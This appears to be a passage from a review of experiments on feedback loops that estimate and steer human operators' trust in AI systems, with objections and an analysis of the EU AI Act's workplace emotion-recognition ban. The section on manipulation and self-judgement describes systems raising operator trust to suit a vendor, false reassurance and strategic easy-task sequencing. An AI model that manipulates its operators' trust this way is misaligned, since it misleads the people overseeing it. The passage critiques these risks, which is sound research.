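The cues made reliance worse in both cases. Perkins and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no significance tests. Participants also began to ignore the messages after about two rounds, so a false cue may quickly worsen reliance and then leave the operator less willing to believe a true one.

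### Predicting whether a cue will help

Okamura and Yamada's rule reacts after an operator has already relied on the machine too much. Fukuchi and Yamada instead tried to predict the operator's next choice. Their participants transcribed 60 CAPTCHA images of distorted characters. For each image, they chose to do it themselves or give it to an AI that was right half the time overall but much better with some styles of image than others. As a cue, the system could show them the AI's confidence in its answer to that image.

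A neural network predicted how likely the participant was to choose the AI, with the cue and without it. The network used the images so far, the participant's choices, the cues she had seen and whether her own answers had matched the AI's. The system then compared both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success:

gap = |predicted chance of choosing the AI − AI's chance of success|

The system compared the AI's chance of success with the predicted probability that the participant would choose the AI. It displayed the cue if doing so would shrink the gap between them by more than a set threshold. In one case, the AI's chance of success was 85.4%. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would choose the AI if shown the cue and a 34.9% chance otherwise, so the cue would reduce the gap from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The system displayed the cue, and the participant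 correctly chose the AI.

One image earlier, the same participant had wrongly rejected the AI after watching it fail three times in a row. The network had estimated about a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without the cue, so the system displayed nothing. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned to associate the image's blue background with reliance and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

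They trained the network on 151 people who had received cues at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of images. It correctly predicted 81.6% of choices in data not used for training. They then tested the selective system on 52 new people, and scored how well participants gave the AI the images it could read and kept the rest for themselves. As the number of cues fell, scores fell with random cues but stayed about the same with selective cues. The difference between these trends was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

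The result supports the modest claim that fewer, well-chosen cues can replace a larger number of cues without making people's choices worse. But the 151 people with random cues had provided the training data earlier. The researchers did not recruit and randomise them alongside the 52, so any difference between the two groups could have affected the comparison.

The system's target, that people choose the AI exactly as often as it succeeds, is also questionable, because people should not choose a machine that way. Participants were right about 84% of the time on the images they kept. If the AI has a 70% chance of reading an image correctly, a participant who gives it such images 70% of the time will get about 74% right, compared with 84% if she keeps them all. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores the person's own ability.

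### Changing what the machine does

A system can also respond to low trust by choosing different tasks. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built by Chen and colleagues (2018) that cleared a table with a person and inferred how much that person trusted it. The robot cleared low-risk objects when trust was low, to build trust, and high-risk objects when trust was high. Fukuchi and Yamada, who cite a later paper on the same model, say that the robot earned people's trust by starting with an easier task.

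Chen and colleagues designed the robot to maximise the team's performance, and raising trust was a means to that end. Whether the higher trust was also better calibrated depends on how similar the tasks are. Clearing unbreakable objects without dropping any is weak evidence that a robot can handle breakable ones. If the person treats the easy successes as proof of general competence, the strategy could produce over-trust when the robot moves on to breakable objects.

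The second project, by Akash and colleagues (2020), concerned cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver keeps watch. Their model linked the driver's trust and workload to the automation's reliability, the complexity of the scene, how much information the car displayed, where the driver looked and whether the driver relied on the automation. It used current trust and workload to calculate how much information the car should display. Warmsley and colleagues describe this calculation but not how drivers responded.

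Another team led by Akash tested controllers of this kind with people in the simulated search for gunmen, and reported that teams performed better when the display varied than with a robot that did not adapt. The goal was again to improve performance rather than to calibrate trust.

### A classifier that asks for help

Warmsley and colleagues came closest to the full loop, estimating both the person's trust and the machine's ability. Their participants supervised an image classifier that sorted pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and airplanes. For each of 50 pictures, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to type in their own label. They then saw the classifier's label and its confidence, and rated their overall trust in the classifier.

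Each participant worked with two versions of the classifier, both right 80% of the time. The "unaware" version used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence. Classifiers often give high probabilities to wrong labels, so this probability is a poor guide to whether the label is right. The "aware" version had a second neural network, trained to output 1 when the first network was right and 0 when it was wrong.

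In the first round, with eight participants, the loop did not estimate trust explicitly. Participants received a request for help when the classifier's confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five percentage points when a participant refused a request and rose by five when a participant stepped in without one.

The adjustment can work against calibration. If an over-trusting participant ignores two requests, the threshold drops to 40%, and the classifier stops asking for help with pictures on which it is 40% confident. As a result, the person who most needs the requests gets fewer. The rule may still help someone who ignores requests because too many are unnecessary.

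In the second round, with eight new participants, a neural network estimated trust from the classifier's accuracy and confidence and from whether the participant had followed its requests. A second network used that estimate to predict whether the participant would help with the next picture, and the system used the prediction to decide when to ask. The trust estimates were typically within about two points of participants' ratings on a 100-point scale.

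That is far more precise than the sensor models, but trust was easier to predict in this task. Participants rated their cumulative trust since the start of the session, with their previous rating and average on the screen, so their answers probably changed slowly. The network was also given whether each label was right, information a working system often wouldn't have.

Reported trust in the aware version was about 34% higher in the first round and 52% higher in the second. The first-round figures for reliance are more informative because the classifier got about 10 of the 50 pictures in each set wrong, so the published averages can be converted into error rates.

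| First round, per 50 pictures | Unaware version | Aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors the participant let through | 4.75 of 10 | 2.37 of 10 |
| Over-reliance rate | 48% | 24% |
| Correct labels the participant replaced needlessly | 9.37 of 40 | 4.1 of 40 |
| Under-reliance rate | 23% | 10% |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Both error rates fell by about half, which higher trust alone would not explain, because a participant who simply trusted the classifier more would have replaced fewer correct labels but let more errors through. The uncorrected errors account for almost the entire difference in team accuracy. Letting through 4.75 errors in 50 pictures gives 90.5%, and letting through 2.37 gives 95.3%. Participants therefore labelled pictures almost perfectly when they stepped in, and the aware version helped mainly because they stepped in on the right pictures. With it, they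 took over about 7.6 of the 10 wrong labels instead of 5.25, although they stepped in less often overall (about 12 times instead of 15).

These results don't show what closing the loop adds, because both versions had the loop. They differed in how well the classifier could detect its own mistakes. The aware version's messages carried better information, so participants who obeyed every message might have done just as well without any adjustment for their trust. Testing the loop would require a control that uses an aware classifier with a fixed threshold. Also comparing unaware classifiers with and without the loop would show whether the loop helps only when the classifier is good at detecting its own mistakes.

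Warmsley and colleagues tested their system on 16 engineers and scientists with AI experience from their own company, HRL Laboratories in California. They have applied for a patent on the technology. In the first round, the difference in trust was large and statistically significant even with eight people (p = 0.0002), but colleagues with technical training may respond to a confidence score differently from a clerk or a driver. The two rounds used different people and methods, so the larger increase in the second round doesn't show that the second loop was better.

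### The CRiDiT test bed

The *CRiDiT* test bed (September 2026) shows how a feedback loop can appear to succeed without changing the operator's trust. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, finance or law tasks, and the software logged 144 steps. It estimated each person's trust mainly from whether they accepted the chatbot's latest answer and partly from their ratings, then subtracted a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness from that estimate.

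An observer largely determined that score. The observer deliberately introduced flaws into some answers, judged how serious each flaw was and entered that judgement into the software. The observer also chose when to send the chatbot an extra prompt, for example to correct an answer. Participants could see both scores and any warning but did not know about the observer.

When the chatbot got worse, people's estimated trust stayed the same in 16 of 25 cases. A general warning to verify the output also had little effect. When the software detected over-trust and displayed the warning without an extra prompt, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

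Corrections seemed to work much better, narrowing the gap between the person's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of over-trust in which the observer used them. But the gap narrowed because each correction counted as good evidence about the chatbot and so raised its score. The person's trust also rose in three of the six cases, although a cure for over-trust should lower it.

Improving the machine can be a good response to over-trust. If someone at the port cleaned the camera's lens and its accuracy rose from 67% to 90%, the clerk who expected 90% would then be right. But in the test bed, the score rose because the observer had recorded a correction, not because anyone had measured the chatbot's accuracy.

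Explanations that added context without correcting anything did worse. The observer used four of them during over-trust. Trust rose after three, and the gap narrowed after only one. Yet the test bed's policy was to use explanations for over-trust and corrections for under-trust.

Another problem was that the software set the chatbot's starting trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying language model's result on a general benchmark, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.658. It therefore classified all 15 people as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. The tolerance bands were also too narrow for gaps of this size, and 103 of the 144 steps fell outside them. The legal tasks had the narrowest band because they carried the most risk, but they triggered the loop least often because their gaps were smaller.

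One legal session shows how the loop could penalise a careful user. After a correction raised the chatbot's score to 0.73, the participant noticed an inconsistency in the corrected answer, and their estimated trust fell to 0.65. The gap of −0.08 was outside the legal band of 0.06, so it counted as under-trust. The standard message for under-trust is "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency." If the inconsistency was real, the participant's judgement did not need correcting.

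The test bed's developers make no causal claims. The study had no control group, and the observer tended to intervene when things were already going badly. Eight of the 21 interventions followed a recent drop in trust, and trust might have recovered without them. The developers present the study as a way to find faults in their design, and it did that well.

### What the loops were compared with

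| Experiment | What the system used to infer trust or reliance | What it did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamura and Yamada | Choice of automatic or manual inspection | Displayed or played a warning | Same always-on reliability indicator, without the warnings |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | History of choices, images and cues | Showed or withheld the AI's confidence | Earlier participants with cues on 0% to 100% of images |
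| Warmsley and colleagues | Responses to requests for help; in the second round, also the classifier's accuracy and confidence | Asked for help or not | Same loop with poorer self-assessment |
| *CRiDiT* | Acceptance of answers, plus ratings | Warned the user; a hidden observer sent extra prompts | None |

An always-on display is the most useful control condition because it is cheaper and simpler than a feedback loop. Okamura and Yamada's control group had one and largely ignored it, but participants in Fukuchi and Yamada's earlier experiment did best when they saw the AI's confidence often. Differences between the displays might explain this. Okamura and Yamada's indicator sat in a corner and described the drone's reliability under current conditions, while Fukuchi and Yamada's confidence score applied to the image that the participant was about to assign. If that is the reason, some operators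 may need a better display more than a loop.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that information on the screen may not be enough. The researchers showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. People's trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. Only one of the introductions the researchers tried reliably affected how well people's judgements of individual cases matched the AI's performance. It warned that small changes to a picture, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the AI's answer.

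Participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had no direct way to learn when the AI was wrong. This may explain why they did not improve. The study therefore provides little evidence about operators who see the results of their decisions.

None of the four experiments in the table cleanly separates the effect of a cue's content from the effect of its timing. Okamura and Yamada had no group that saw the written message at times unrelated to their behaviour, so the message might have led any group that read it during the storm to switch to manual inspection. A stronger design would pair each participant in the feedback loop with a control participant who receives the same messages at the same points in the task, regardless of the control participant's own behaviour. If the participants in the loop still did better, the likely reason would be that the messages adapted to the individual.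 Fukuchi and Yamada's random cues come closest to this design.

The experiments also measured success differently. Okamura and Yamada reduced people's reliance on the machine when it was unreliable, and Fukuchi and Yamada measured whether people relied on the AI for the right images. Both studies provide evidence of better-calibrated reliance, but neither measured trust as an attitude. Warmsley and colleagues did, and found higher trust and fewer cases of both over-reliance and under-reliance.

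The headline percentages from Warmsley and colleagues don't show whether trust itself became more accurate. If ratings are read as expected accuracy, and average trust in the unaware version had been 50, a 34% increase would have brought it to 67, closer to the classifier's accuracy of 80%. If it had been 70, the same increase would have brought it to 94, farther from 80% than before. Warmsley and colleagues call the increase a by-product of calibration, and the reliance figures are better evidence of that.

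None of the four loops used signals from the brain, skin, heart or eyes. CRiDiT's developers considered heart rate an unreliable sign of trust. The driving model by Akash and colleagues included gaze, but Warmsley and colleagues, in describing it, report no results from a live trial.

Bodily signals were also less necessary in all four tasks, because every checkpoint, image or answer required a decision that gave the system new evidence about reliance. An operator who only monitors, such as the one at the pump controller, would give these loops almost no such evidence.

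## Objections to steering trust, and the law on monitoring operators

Two of the working feedback loops corrected reliance without measuring trust as an attitude, and some researchers consider trust an unnecessary middle step. Others object to calibration as a goal, or to letting a machine influence its operator's trust at all.

### Measuring reliance without trust

An employer wants operators to accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and can count both without measuring their trust. Lee's framework for evaluating logs takes this position and leaves out reported trust, as does a 2024 measure of reliance by Guo and others. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes Guo's measure as comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The weak correlation between trust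 and reliance supports leaving trust out, because an estimate of trust adds its own error to any prediction of behaviour.

A related objection is that engineers should work on the machine instead of the operator. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that US defence research mostly tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability, and seldom studied operators' trust directly. They consider such features necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on personality, past experience and the situation.

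The main reply is that reliance figures don't show why operators rely on a system. With an estimate of trust, the employer could tell whether a clerk who accepts wrong readings needs better information or just more time to check. The estimate could also give an earlier warning where failures are rare, since an operator's expectations may be badly wrong long before a failure exposes them.

Neither advantage requires the system to steer trust. Where decisions are frequent and the right answers are known quickly, as at the port, the employer could manage reliance directly and ask about trust only when the figures get worse. A running trust estimate is easier to justify for operators who mostly watch, but harder to test, because they take few actions to check it against.

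### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol object to judging decisions by calibrated trust. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the recommendation, which was correct, but that doesn't show whether the decision was good.

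They distinguish small-world problems, where people can list the possible states and outcomes, from large-world problems, where they can't. They argue that calibration suits only small worlds because it assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's output is correct, that the standard for judging it stays stable, and that the goals and options are fixed.

A forecast can be well calibrated without anyone knowing the answer in advance. If a well-calibrated tool gives a 10% chance of injury on each of 500 hikes, about 50 of them should end in injury. This weakens their premise that calibration presupposes an oracle, even if nobody can say which path will avoid a head injury. Calibration does need outcomes from many similar cases, so the objection holds for truly unusual decisions, which have no such record.

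The premise about stability fails only for some kinds of change. Rain changes a camera's accuracy, and a feedback loop exists partly to respond to that. But if the tool's advice gradually led the hiker to value speed over safety, the standard itself would change. The tool would then look better without having improved, and no estimate of its accuracy would reveal this.

The premise about fixed goals is the hardest to defend. Even if the hiker should have trusted the tool about distance and not about safety, which Lee and See call functional specificity, she would first have had to realise that shelter mattered more than distance. A loop that compared her trust with the tool's accuracy on distances would make no correction.

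Benk and Sokol propose that AI should also help people work out their goals and options and choose a strategy, such as waiting or asking someone experienced. They present no experiment. They also admit that how well someone made a decision is hard to judge, since most people would call the hiker's choice a failure however well she made it. Their argument also applies to measures of reliance and team performance, which depend on there being a right answer.

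They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which include the pothole inspections, CAPTCHAs and labelled pictures in the experiments where closed-loop calibration succeeded. The objection matters more for the open-ended tasks in the *CRiDiT* test bed.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, keep trust as a target but aim only to keep it "good enough" for the task, which they call trust satisficing. Much other research on robots studies how to repair trust after a failure. The trust required changes during a mission, and people may trust a robot enough to map an empty building but not enough to work near civilians.

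When trust is too low, the team can raise it, or leave the operator's attitude alone and give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt prefer the second option for morally difficult choices, such as whether to keep watching a building or help a civilian leave, where they doubt a robot could or should earn enough trust to decide.

Suppose a search requires trust of at least 0.60. If an operator's trust is 0.70 and the robot succeeds 95% of the time, a calibration loop would interrupt her to close the gap of 0.25, while a satisficing loop would leave her to work. But if smoke cuts the robot's success rate to 45%, her trust is still above the minimum and now 0.25 too high. Webb and Hunt propose "dampening" trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. That requires comparing trust with trustworthiness, as calibration does, so their proposal reduces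 unnecessary corrections but doesn't replace calibration.

The framework has not had a full test. Webb and Hunt describe a 2024 experiment in which 22 people each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two robots while the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in trust, measured by questionnaires before and after, correlated with how closely a participant's movements matched those of the robot they used most, but the researchers did not use this measure to control a robot. Webb and Hunt hope that movement could give early warning of falling trust. They also suggest that moving together builds trust, so the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

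### Manipulation and self-judgement

A system that can correct an operator's trust can also raise or lower it to suit the system's owner. A vendor that earns money from use has a reason to prefer high trust, and a detailed model of what reassures each operator would help the vendor increase it. Reassurance can raise trust even when it is false, as the failing robot's apology in the search-and-rescue game showed.

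Webb and Hunt recommend "trust priming" before a mission, mainly by teaching people how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They expect this to raise trust. They cite a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn and others in which information given beforehand changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people thought a chatbot was. But if the robot is poor, accurate teaching should lower trust, so even a well-meant programme would reward leaving out the failures if it counted only higher trust as success.

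One useful test is whether a message or a robot's behavior would still work if the operator knew the reason for it. "Today's accuracy is 67%" passes, because the operator can check the figure and easily see why it is shown. Having a robot start with easy objects to win someone's trust may not pass, because a person who knew this would give the early successes less weight.

A system's estimate of its own trustworthiness can also be wrong, which can mislead operators without anyone intending it. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A calibration loop that relied on that car's view of the road would probably not have warned the driver.

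The usual reply is to take the judgement away from the system. The EDPS describes institutionalised distrust, an approach Laux developed in 2023 for human oversight of automated decisions. It assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken, so it requires organisations to justify their systems in writing, rotate overseers, involve several people and publish test results. It also lets affected people go to court. If this approach were applied to trust calibration, someone other than the vendor would set the target and measure the machine's accuracy, and auditors could read every message the loop had sent.

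An outside measurement can't keep up with changes in the weather, though. One compromise would let the system lower an operator's trust on its own evidence, but raise it only on evidence that someone else has checked. Operators would then sometimes under-trust the system for longer than necessary, but that is usually the less serious mistake where a missed fault could injure someone.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

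The EU's AI Act restricts what a trust estimator may measure. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's prohibitions have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

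The ban is partly due to doubt about the science. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page lists the shortcomings of such systems as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The trust-sensing experiments have similar weaknesses.

The Commission approved non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025, and all language versions have been available since 29 July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

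### Whether trust counts as an emotion

The Act doesn't list trust among its examples of emotions, which include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but the list is not exhaustive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion so that companies can't avoid the ban by changing the label. Lee and See's standard definition calls trust an attitude. A vendor could answer that its product estimates only how accurate the operator expects the machine to be, which is a belief. This may not be enough, since Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* considers even attentiveness, focus and boredom relevant to the definition.

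A company might instead claim to predict what the operator will do next. That could count as inferring an intention, which the definition mentions but the ban does not. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out, but the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering them.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as biometric data. The Act defines it as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which would cover data from most of the sensors in the trust experiments. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also requires that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification, which a skin-conductance reading might not do. The guidelines apply the Act's wider definition to the ban, but the European Commission's *Recital 14* page says that the term should be read in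 light of the GDPR. The guidelines also extend the ban to some records of behaviour. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that they apply it to systems that infer emotions from keystrokes.

The table applies these readings to methods of estimating trust at work. No court ruling stands behind it.

| Method | Likely position under the ban | What is unsettled |
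|---|---|---|
| Counting overrides or asking for ratings | Outside, because the data are not biometric | Little, unless the system also analyses how the operator types or moves |
| Estimating trust from EEG, skin, heart or gaze | Probably inside, unless the safety exception applies | Whether trust counts as an emotion, and which definition of biometric data applies |
| Predicting overrides from the same signals | Unclear | Whether the ban covers intentions |
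| Detecting fatigue from the same signals | Outside, because fatigue is a physical state | Where fatigue ends and stress or inattention begins |

### Exceptions and other duties

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, not property. The port couldn't use it to estimate the clerk's trust from her pupils just because misrouted containers cost money. A chemical plant might qualify if a missed alarm could kill someone, but it would still have to show that no less intrusive method would work. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the exception might allow stress or attention monitoring in dangerous work such as construction and transport, but not general stress monitoring in an office.

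Laboratory research can largely continue. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* notes that the Act's general exclusions for research, testing and development still apply to practices it otherwise bans. The exclusion for pre-release testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company needs legal advice before trying its trust sensors on working operators.

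The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, under Article 2(3). This matters because much of the research on operator trust concerns soldiers and military pilots. A trust estimator built for the military would come under the Act if a civilian airline or port bought it.

A trust estimator that avoids the ban may still be classed as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The high-risk category includes permitted emotion recognition systems and AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour. An estimator that uses only override logs could therefore be high-risk. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

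One of those duties, unlike the ban, gives some reason to monitor operators. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. It doesn't require anyone to measure trust, and it has no matching duty for under-trust. Employers could address over-reliance without body sensors, by using planted test cases or training operators on the system's failures.

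Experience alone doesn't prevent automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The Act also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. That rule would probably allow a false reassurance that wasted an hour of the clerk's time, but it might prohibit one that led a plant operator to ignore a failing valve.

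### Fear of appraisal

Participants in the sensing experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and most did not work for the people reading their data. Their cooperation is weak evidence that operators would accept the same monitoring from an employer, who is harder to refuse. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in voices on its calls. The Hungarian data protection authority gave weight to the imbalance of power between employer and employee, and ordered the bank to stop the analysis.

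Operators have reason to ask who will see the estimates. Webb and Hunt suggest that robots could share them with a command centre. The robots would also estimate how far to trust each human teammate, and a fall in that estimate might lead to closer monitoring of the person. Such a system could help a commander reassign a dangerous task, but a soldier might reasonably feel that it was being used to judge their performance.

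Fear of appraisal can also change the behaviour the system measures. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. In the earlier example, clerks with low trust in the camera overrode 40% of its readings and clerks with high trust overrode 10%. If the port started counting overrides in appraisals, clerks with low trust might cut theirs to 15%. Ten accepted readings in a row would then be weaker evidence that a clerk trusts the camera.

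An estimator that began with a 0.7 probability that the clerk's trust was high, and still used the old rates, would now put that probability at 0.99. With the new rates, it should be 0.81, assuming her trust hasn't changed. If it were raining, the loop might warn her against over-trusting a camera she already doubts. The port would see few overrides and might conclude that the clerks were satisfied with the system.

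Appraisal could also distort the figures in the other direction. If managers punished missed errors more than delays, clerks might retype codes they believed were right. Body sensors wouldn't avoid the problem, because being judged is stressful and a model could misclassify that stress as distrust.

The best protection is to keep trust estimates out of appraisals and tell operators so. Under the safety exception, the guidelines already bar employers from using data collected for safety for any other purpose. Operators would still have to believe the promise, and one disciplinary case that used the data could change how everyone behaves.
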